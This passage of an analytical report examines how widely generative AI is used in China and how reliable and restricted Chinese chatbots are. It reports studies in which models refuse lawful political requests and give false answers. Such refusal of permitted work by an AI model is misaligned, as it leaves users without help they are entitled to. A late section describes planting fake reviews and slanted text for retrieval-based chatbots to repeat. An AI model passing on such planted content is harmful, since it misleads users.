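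Microsoft's figure for China may therefore be little more than an estimate of how many people use DeepSeek. Misra and colleagues equate 20% of China's working-age population with about 195 million people, which implies a base of 975 million. Microsoft's 16.3% for late 2025 would then be about 159 million users, and DeepSeek's 89% market share would be 141 million of them. QuestMobile estimates that DeepSeek had 130 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, and Xsignal estimates 165 million in June. The match could be partly coincidence, because the periods differ and Microsoft doesn't explain how it measures market share.

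The phone estimate is another weak point. Microsoft assumes that the balance between phones and computers is the same for AI as for the web in general, and that this relationship stays stable. In China, the balance has been shifting quickly. According to QuestMobile, AI websites on computers lost users in the year to June 2026, while AI-native apps on phones boomed. A method that extrapolates from computer use to phone use would miss this growth and show stagnation.

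China's rate rose by 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest increase of any economy in Microsoft's list. The Spring Festival campaigns ran in the same quarter, and a measure that covered Chinese phones well would very likely have picked up at least some of their effect.

Two other features of the method could lower China's figure. When a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the average for its region, Microsoft uses the regional average instead, which would reduce the estimate for a country where people mostly use phones. And if few Chinese users agree to share data, the second step would pull China's result towards the world average. China's figure was close to that average in 2025: 15.4% against a world average of 15.1% in the first half of the year, and 16.3% for both in the second. Microsoft doesn't publish the ratios or the rates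 of agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether either rule affected China's figure.

Misra and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that data are limited for Russia, Iran and "partly China" and that estimates for these places may be incomplete. They also concede that their assumptions about phones are hard to validate, and suggest adding data from firms that measure mobile apps. The report for the first quarter of 2026 does not repeat the warning about China. It says that no single metric is perfect and refers readers to the paper for details.

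Microsoft doesn't seem to have revised the method. The report for early 2026 still cites the paper from November 2025, and Our World in Data listed the same 19 tools in spring 2026. The definition also appears unchanged in the September edition, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), a Thai news report.

Microsoft's data are more convincing on what happened in early 2025. After DeepSeek released its new model in January, the share of working-age people in China using AI rose from 8% to 20%, measured as a three-month average. CNNIC's count also doubled in the first half of the year. CNNIC relies on a telephone survey and Microsoft on computer records, and because these methods are independent, the jump was almost certainly real. The jump shows up in Microsoft's data because DeepSeek, which caused much of it, is on Microsoft's list.

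The 20% figure also shows that the official-looking 15.4% for the first half of 2025 does not measure that period alone. Unless they state otherwise, Misra and colleagues combine data going back to late 2024, so their table includes months before DeepSeek became popular. It is unclear whether the later editions do the same. If they don't, Microsoft's series implies that AI use in China fell from 20% to about 16% during 2025, a decline that no Chinese source supports.

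### How much of the gap the definitions explain

The table sets out what each figure measures. Xinhua gives the end of June as the date for CNNIC's latest count.

| Source | Period | Ages | Base | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC | Six months to December 2025 | Users aged six and over | Whole population | Any use of generative AI | 42.8% |
| CNNIC | Six months to June 2026 (presumed) | Users aged six and over | Whole population | Any use of generative AI | over 50% |
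| Kagan | Past year, surveyed in 2026 | Adults | Adults who are online | Any use of AI tools | 89% |
| Microsoft | Second half of 2025 | 15 to 64 | Everyone of that age | A visit to one of 19 tools | 16.3% |
| Microsoft | January to March 2026 | 15 to 64 | Everyone of that age | A visit to one of 19 tools | 16.4% |

The CNNIC and Microsoft estimates are most directly comparable for the second half of 2025. The gap between their rates widens when both cover the same age range, because people of working age use AI more than the population as a whole. CNNIC counted 412 million users aged 20 to 59. Adding most internet users aged 15 to 19 and perhaps half of the users over 60 gives around 490 million, or 50% of Microsoft's base of 975 million. That is three times Microsoft's rate.

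The period measured may explain a large part of that. Microsoft presents its figure as covering half a year, but it filters users month by month, so the result may be closer to a monthly count. App data for December 2025 suggest that monthly users were about 65% of the people who had used an AI app in the previous six months. Applying that ratio to the 490 million gives about 320 million monthly users.

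Microsoft's list of tools could account for much of the remainder. The largest Chinese products on it are Qwen and DeepSeek. Xsignal counted 72 million monthly users of Qwen in January 2026 and roughly 160 million of DeepSeek outside its peak in April, so at most about 230 million people can have used either one.

| Step | People | Share of those aged 15 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| CNNIC's count for December 2025, all ages | 602 million | – |
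| Users aged 15 to 64 | about 490 million | 50% |
| Those active in a given month | about 320 million | 33% |
| Monthly users of DeepSeek or Qwen, all ages | up to about 230 million | up to 24% |
| Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 | about 159 million | 16.3% |

These steps take the count from 602 million to 230 million, which accounts for about 370 million of the 443 million people separating the two totals. The steps are rough because they combine data from four sources, and the 65% ratio rests on device records. If Microsoft does measure use over six months, the second step no longer applies, and the missing apps and phones have to account for more of the gap. Either way, Microsoft's figure leaves out most of the generative AI that people in China use, so it doesn't show that CNNIC has exaggerated by a factor of three.

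Less evidence is available to explain the 39-point gap between CNNIC's and Kagan's rates. Assuming a total of 700 million users, calculating CNNIC's rate among online adults instead of the whole population raises it from 50% to at most about 59%, which accounts for nine of those points. The other 30 must come from the sample, the wording and the longer period, and their effects can't be separated until Kagan publishes its respondents' ages and education.

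South Korea offers a partial check on both sources, because the tools people use most there, ChatGPT and Gemini, are on Microsoft's list. Kagan's 79% is about twice the 40.6% that 凤凰网 reports from Microsoft for the second quarter of 2026. In China, Kagan's figure is more than five times Microsoft's. A difference of two to one may be normal between a web survey and Windows records. If so, the rest of the gap in China would be due to apps missing from Microsoft's list. India complicates this explanation, because ChatGPT and Gemini lead there too, yet Kagan's 86% is almost five times Microsoft's 17.6%. Part of this gap arises because only about 71% of Indians are online, according to the internet rates that Misra and colleagues used. Microsoft's method of estimating phone use probably also works badly in countries where many people have no computer.

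### Does China lead?

China almost certainly has more generative AI users than the United States, the European Union, Japan or South Korea, and probably more than any other country. It does not have the highest share of users in its population. It is uncertain whether its share is higher or lower than that of the United States or the EU.

Microsoft is the only source here that measures all of these places the same way. The numbers of people in the table are approximate, calculated by multiplying each rate by the working-age population. The second-quarter figures are as reported by 凤凰网.

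| | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Users, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 16.4% | – | 160 million |
| India | 15.7% | 17.6% | – | 175 million |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 70 million |
| European Union | – | about 35% | – | 100 million |
| Japan | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% | 17 million |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 13 million |
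| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% | – |

The 35% for the EU is a population-weighted average of the 22 member states Microsoft lists, since Microsoft doesn't publish a rate for the EU as a whole. Their rates range from 17.5% in Romania to 48.4% in Ireland, all above China's.

Microsoft finds more than twice as many users in China as in the United States, even without counting Doubao. CNNIC's count of 700 million is about twice the entire US population and well over the EU's population of about 450 million.

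India is the only country that could have more users than China. Misra and colleagues called China the world's largest AI market in 2025, but by early 2026 Microsoft's rates put India slightly ahead. That is probably because the list of tools includes India's most popular chatbots and leaves out China's. If the Kagan survey's rates held for all online adults, China would have about 819 million adult users and India roughly 600 million. Both totals are surely too high, but China's lead is more plausible, since more people are online in China and its survey rate is at least as high as India's.

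China is unlikely to be ahead of Singapore or the United Arab Emirates in the share of people using generative AI, even if CNNIC's count is used instead of Microsoft's estimate for China. If all the users added in the first half of 2026 were aged 15 to 64, CNNIC's count would imply a rate of about 60% for that age group. Microsoft puts Singapore at 64.3% and the United Arab Emirates at 73.3% according to RYT9, or 70.1% according to 凤凰网, whose figure is identical to the one for the previous quarter. Microsoft may overestimate both countries' rates, but its method generally produces lower rates than surveys do.

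Ranking China against the United States, the EU and Japan is harder. Comparing CNNIC's 60% directly with Microsoft's 33.0% for the United States would be misleading, because CNNIC asked people about six months of use, while Microsoft used computer records. The monthly estimate of 33% for China in late 2025 is somewhat fairer to use, and would put China close to the United States and South Korea in the same period, well ahead of Japan and behind France (44.0%). But Microsoft may undercount phone use in those countries as well, and correcting only China's figure favours China.

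Kagan ranks China first, India second and South Korea third, while Microsoft ranks them in the opposite order. Kagan's ten-point lead for China over South Korea is too large to be sampling error unless the surveys were very small, but it could come from differences between the panels. The lead also shrinks when use is measured as a share of all adults, because nearly all South Korean adults are online and a larger share of Chinese adults are not. If about 92% of people in China are online, the rate Misra and colleagues used, 89% of online adults would be about 82% of all adults, compared with a little under 79% in South Korea. That gap is too small to show reliably which country is ahead.

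China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so the estimate for China also affects the world average. Replacing Microsoft's late-2025 figure for China (16.3%) with the monthly estimate of 33% would raise the world average from 16.3% to around 19%.

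## How reliable and how free the answers are

About three-quarters of China's AI users use it to answer questions, so much of its value to them depends on whether the answers are right. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the leading Chinese assistants did well on a medical exam and common health questions, but much worse on obscure facts and questions meant to mislead them. They also refused or sidestepped many requests about Chinese politics, where government rules restrict what they may write.

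Most of the accuracy tests used older versions of the chatbots than people use now. Several tested Doubao 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* tests newer versions on China's pharmacist licensing exam, including Doubao 2.0, Qwen 3.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi 2.6. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Newer versions probably make fewer mistakes, but we can't tell how many fewer from the older scores.

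### Factual errors

The University of Hong Kong's business school tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese for hallucination (港大經管學院, *AI大語言模型幻覺控制能力深度評測報告*, 2025). Hallucinations are statements that sound plausible but are false or don't fit the request. Some questions asked for a fact, some contained an invented fact, and some rested on a contradiction that the model had to notice. A separate part of the test checked whether answers followed instructions and stayed consistent with the text supplied. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

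| Model | Factual accuracy | Faithfulness to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking mode) | 73 | 92 |
| GPT-5 (thinking mode) | 72 | 100 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (thinking mode) | 60 | 84 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 | 88 |
| Qwen3 (thinking mode) | 55 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 51 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 80 |
| Hunyuan-T1 (Tencent) | 49 | 80 |
| Kimi | 47 | 80 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo (Baidu) | 31 | 72 |

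All 37 models did better at following the request than at getting facts right. The school's summary doesn't give the number of questions, but every factual score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 75, and every faithfulness score matches a whole number out of 25. If those were the totals, Doubao 1.5 Pro got 32 of 75 factual questions wrong. The margin of error on its score would be about 11 points, so its eight-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 could be due to chance. Its 15-point deficit to GPT-5 would be about the largest gap that chance could plausibly explain.

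The testers chose questions that tend to expose hallucination, including some about invented events, which few people ask a chatbot about. Doubao's score of 57 therefore doesn't mean that 43% of its everyday answers were wrong.

Questions about obscure but real facts are closer to normal use. For a test in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), team members wrote short questions from their own specialist fields, such as how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. The team kept 39 questions and ran each four times. DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave wrong answers 25.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 32.1% of the time. The questions were easier overall than those in SimpleQA, the widely used test they were modelled on.

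R1-0528 declined to answer for lack of knowledge only 1.3% of the time, and V3.1 never did, so users get little warning that an answer is a guess. An app that searches the web may do better on such questions, but it depends on the quality of the pages it finds.

Chinese models took the top three places on the Chinese questions in *MAD-Fact* (2025), which scores long answers for the facts they contain. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Doubao 1.5 Pro were nearly 10 percentage points ahead of DeepSeek-V3 in third. GPT-4-Turbo came first in English but only fifth or sixth in Chinese, depending on the scoring, so results in English are a poor guide to the answers people get in Chinese. The Chinese models' lead doesn't contradict the Hong Kong ranking, because GPT-4-Turbo is a much older model than GPT-5.

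### Health answers

Many people use AI for health questions, where mistakes could do more damage than in most other areas. According to company figures in CNNIC's 57th report, Ant Group's AI health app had more than 30 million monthly users by December 2025, and JD Health's medical assistants had served over 50 million people in total. People also ask general chatbots about their health.

Two studies scored language models' answers to patients' questions against medical guidelines, on a scale from 0 to 3. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* and *Benchmarking the readability, quality, and educational suitability of large language models*, which is about whooping cough, each assessed 20 answers per model.

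| Model | Bladder cancer | Whooping cough |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5) | 2.63 | 2.85 |
| DeepSeek | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| Doubao | 2.12 | 2.42 |
| Wenxin Yiyan (Baidu) | – | 1.77 |
| Kimi | 1.75 | – |
| Gemini | 1.49 | 1.56 |

Neither study found any harmful advice or any answer that directly contradicted the guidelines. The weaker models lost points mainly by leaving out important information. The whooping cough figures need some caution because the study reports an overall average of 1.71, but the five scores in the table average 2.25.

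The two studies found no harmful advice from Doubao, which is reassuring, but they covered only 40 of its answers. Even if those were a random sample of answers to health questions, the true rate of harmful advice could plausibly be up to about 7%. Ruling out a rate of 1%, which would still affect a great many people on an app of Doubao's size, would require a much larger test.

Doubao also scored lower than DeepSeek in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, a study of questions about bruised lungs. Doubao's median score for reliability was 13, compared with 18 for DeepSeek and 17 for ChatGPT. It scored 58.5 on whether a patient could tell from the answer what to do, while the other two each scored 80. Doubao is China's most popular assistant, but it did worse than DeepSeek, which has less than a third as many users, in all three studies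 that tested both on patients' questions.

In *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini gave 75 answers in Chinese about heart disease, and 72 were acceptable. DeepSeek R1 had the highest average accuracy score, 5.80 out of 6.

Chatbots also did well in *Tests of large language models' medical competence and application*, which gave ten of them a Chinese exam in rehabilitation medicine. All ten passed. Baidu's ERNIE Bot X1 Turbo scored 93.5% and Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 91.5%. The Chinese models got 9.6% of the questions wrong, and the foreign ones 14.8%. Two-thirds of the Chinese models' mistakes concerned theory, and the rest concerned clinical decisions and case analysis.

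An exam question contains all the information needed to answer it, and researchers phrase patients' questions clearly, but a worried person may leave out an important symptom. None of these studies followed real patients to see what they did with the advice.

### What the rules require

Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have governed AI services open to the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main provisions. Article 4 requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before release. The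 Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces the rules and can fine or close a company that breaks them.

A technical standard turns these broad terms into a test. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a research institute in Slovakia, explains how it works:

1. The company prepares 2,000 test questions covering the risks that the standard lists, which include political violations, discrimination and breaches of intellectual property.
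2. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within the limits the state has set.
3. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions in the set.
4. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

The third requirement discourages companies from refusing everything that sounds political. But CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless test questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse many other harmless questions on subjects close to sensitive ones.

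According to CNNIC, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Another 435 apps or functions had registered with local branches of the regulator, a simpler route for products that use a model someone else has already filed. These counts don't show how many people use each product or how accurate it is.

The system now extends to AI that runs on the phone itself. The regulator announced the first seven such services in July 2026 and three more in September, according to the telecommunications newspaper 人民邮电报. Foreign companies also have to adapt. The advocacy group Human Rights in China writes in its monthly digital rights report (HRIC, 2026) that Apple's AI received approval for China on condition that it uses Alibaba's Qwen and works with Baidu.

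Separate rules require AI-made content to carry a visible label for people and a hidden one that software can read. A label can help someone recognise a fake video, but it doesn't show whether an AI-written answer is true.

### What the assistants refuse to do

Chinese models refuse far more often when a request concerns China than when the same request concerns another country. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 alongside four American models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or criticising a policy. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the refusal rates in English.

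| | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the 62-point gap for the Chinese models, because the activity was the same in each version. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

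The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%). They refused more than half of the requests to organise support for the government. This resembles older findings that Chinese censors have focused more on posts that could bring people together than on criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, so they block some speech that carries little risk of protest.

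The models generally distinguished criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the plain criticism as involving no mobilisation. Doubao refused to classify some of the requests about organising in China.

These were requests for help with political activity, and most people use chatbots for other things. Refusals are rare on general subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of it in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. Unlike the GPT models' refusals, DeepSeek's were concentrated on topics such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

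A user who avoids politics may therefore hardly notice the limits, though they sometimes affect other topics too. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Answers that leave out or change the facts

Pan and Xu tested factual questions about politics, which are closer to what people ask chatbots than requests to organise a petition. They drew 145 questions from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put the questions to four Chinese and five foreign models, mostly versions from 2023, in up to 100 separate conversations each.

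When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8%. The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker general ability in the Chinese models can't explain most of the gap.

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models in that part of the study. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at 8.3%, within the foreign models' range, so the higher rate wasn't common to all Chinese models.

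Pan and Xu don't claim to prove that regulation caused the difference. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused least often, which fits that explanation, but its university origins could also explain why it refused so little.

DeepSeek's newer models behave similarly. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The critical claims had appeared in mainstream Western reporting or human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims than for the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving the critical claims.

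Official language also appears in answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, plus Taiwan. Kimi's answer about Australia's view of the international order, for example, soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. In English, such material replaced much of the answer in 551 of the 5,760 responses about the 36 countries, or almost 10%. The models answered questions about food, geography and most economic subjects normally.

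The problem was much worse in Chinese. For the ten most sensitive topics, the table gives the share of answers in which material about China replaced a substantial part of the answer.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Qwen's steady 14% shows that a Chinese model can pass the official test without behaving like Kimi. But CEIAS found censorship in 97.5% of Qwen's answers about Taiwan, and even a question about Taiwanese food produced a statement that Taiwan belongs to China. CEIAS asked each question once and had Claude score the answers, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large differences.

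Liu and colleagues also repeated their test in Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries was around 20 points, 42 points smaller than in English. However, in 23% of political answers in Chinese, the models changed direction or gave heavily qualified help without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Refusal rates alone therefore understate the limits on answers in Chinese, the language that nearly all users in China type in.

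### Are the limits in the model or the app?

People in China mostly use a company's own app, but CEIAS and Pan and Xu sent their questions through an API, a connection that lets programs exchange data. An app can apply further filters. When Pan and Xu checked Ernie Bot's app by hand, it sometimes suggested a change of subject and erased the conversation, which their main test couldn't detect. API tests may therefore show fewer restrictions than users encounter.

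*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers similar evidence. DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 sensitive questions about China differed clearly from those of other models, but the copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference. On 100 questions about American politics, both copies answered much like the other models. However, CEIAS cites an earlier study that found censorship in copies of R1 running on researchers' own machines, so filters outside the model can't fully explain the censorship.

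Foreign models aren't a neutral standard either. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a Fortune article, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. One possible cause, according to Pan and Xu, is that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text that developers use for training. HRIC also reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten leading models, some of them from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for criticism involving countries that restrict speech and 14% of those involving more permissive countries.

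### The arguments for and against the rules

The Chinese government presents its rules as a way to encourage innovation while protecting privacy and public safety. The 人民邮电报 article sets out the official case in more detail, saying that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". It lists harms that have little to do with criticism of the state, such as fraudsters imitating the faces and voices of relatives to get money, and video makers turning classic novels and revolutionary films into crude parodies. It also cites a Japanese newspaper report that people in Japan paid 5,000 yen for 30-second AI videos that falsify the history of the invasion of China.

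HRIC objects that the rules treat political conformity as part of safety. It cites a July 2026 report that found China's technical standards classify departures from Party-approved accounts as a security risk. In HRIC's own test, Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989, but gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump. HRIC also fears that Chinese models and standards will spread these limits to other countries.

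HRIC asked only a few questions, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger and more careful test. The official case is strong on fraud and impersonation, which harm people whatever their politics, but a government could ban AI fraud without Article 4's political clauses. The case doesn't justify an assistant refusing to help with a lawful petition or giving a false account of a Nobel laureate.

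### Planted content and enforcement

An answer can also be wrong because someone has planted material for the chatbot to find. A chatbot that searches the web writes its answer from the pages it retrieves, so a company can publish dozens of flattering reviews, product rankings and invented expert opinions in the hope that the chatbot will repeat them. The repeated claims would look like neutral advice, without the label that search engine advertisements normally have.

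People could use the same method for political purposes. According to the 人民邮电报 article, right-wing groups in Japan are trying to get their version of wartime history into the text that AI systems learn from. The article doesn't show that any Chinese assistant has repeated that version.

Chinese authorities have published several figures on the misuse of AI, which the newspaper also reports:

| Action | Period | Result |
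|---|---|---|
| Campaign against the misuse of AI applications | Up to September 2026 | Over 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts penalised, and action against 2,400 websites and apps |
| Police cases of AI-made online rumours | First half of 2026 | Over 170 cases and 190 people |
| Removal of AI parodies of classic films and series | September 2026 | Nearly 13,000 videos and over 30 accounts |

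These figures count action by the authorities and platforms against content and the people who spread it, not how often chatbots give wrong answers. The campaign's published examples cover false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. The newspaper doesn't list planted product recommendations as a category, so the totals can't show how common such recommendations are.

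A rise in removals could mean more abuse, stricter enforcement or better detection. The police figure also depends on what officials regard as a rumour, and Chinese censors remove more than falsehoods. HRIC reports that critical posts about a deadly dam breach in Guangxi disappeared from WeChat in July 2026.

### Measured harms and feared ones

Researchers have measured errors, omissions and political restrictions in the answers. The fraud and fake videos also exist, though removal figures are a poor measure of their extent. Harm to readers is much less certain. The health studies didn't record any patient who delayed treatment because of a chatbot, and the political studies didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's opinions.

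That harm depends partly on whether people believe what they read. At least 43% of AI users also used a search engine in the second half of 2025, so they could easily have checked an answer, but this doesn't show that they did. Pan and Xu expect censorship to affect people with little political knowledge most, because they often turn to chatbots for background facts, while well-informed people may ask sensitive questions largely to test the system. That is plausible, but testing it would require surveys or experiments with users. Planted advertising and the spread of Chinese political limits abroad are also reasonable concerns, but these studies don't measure their effects on users.
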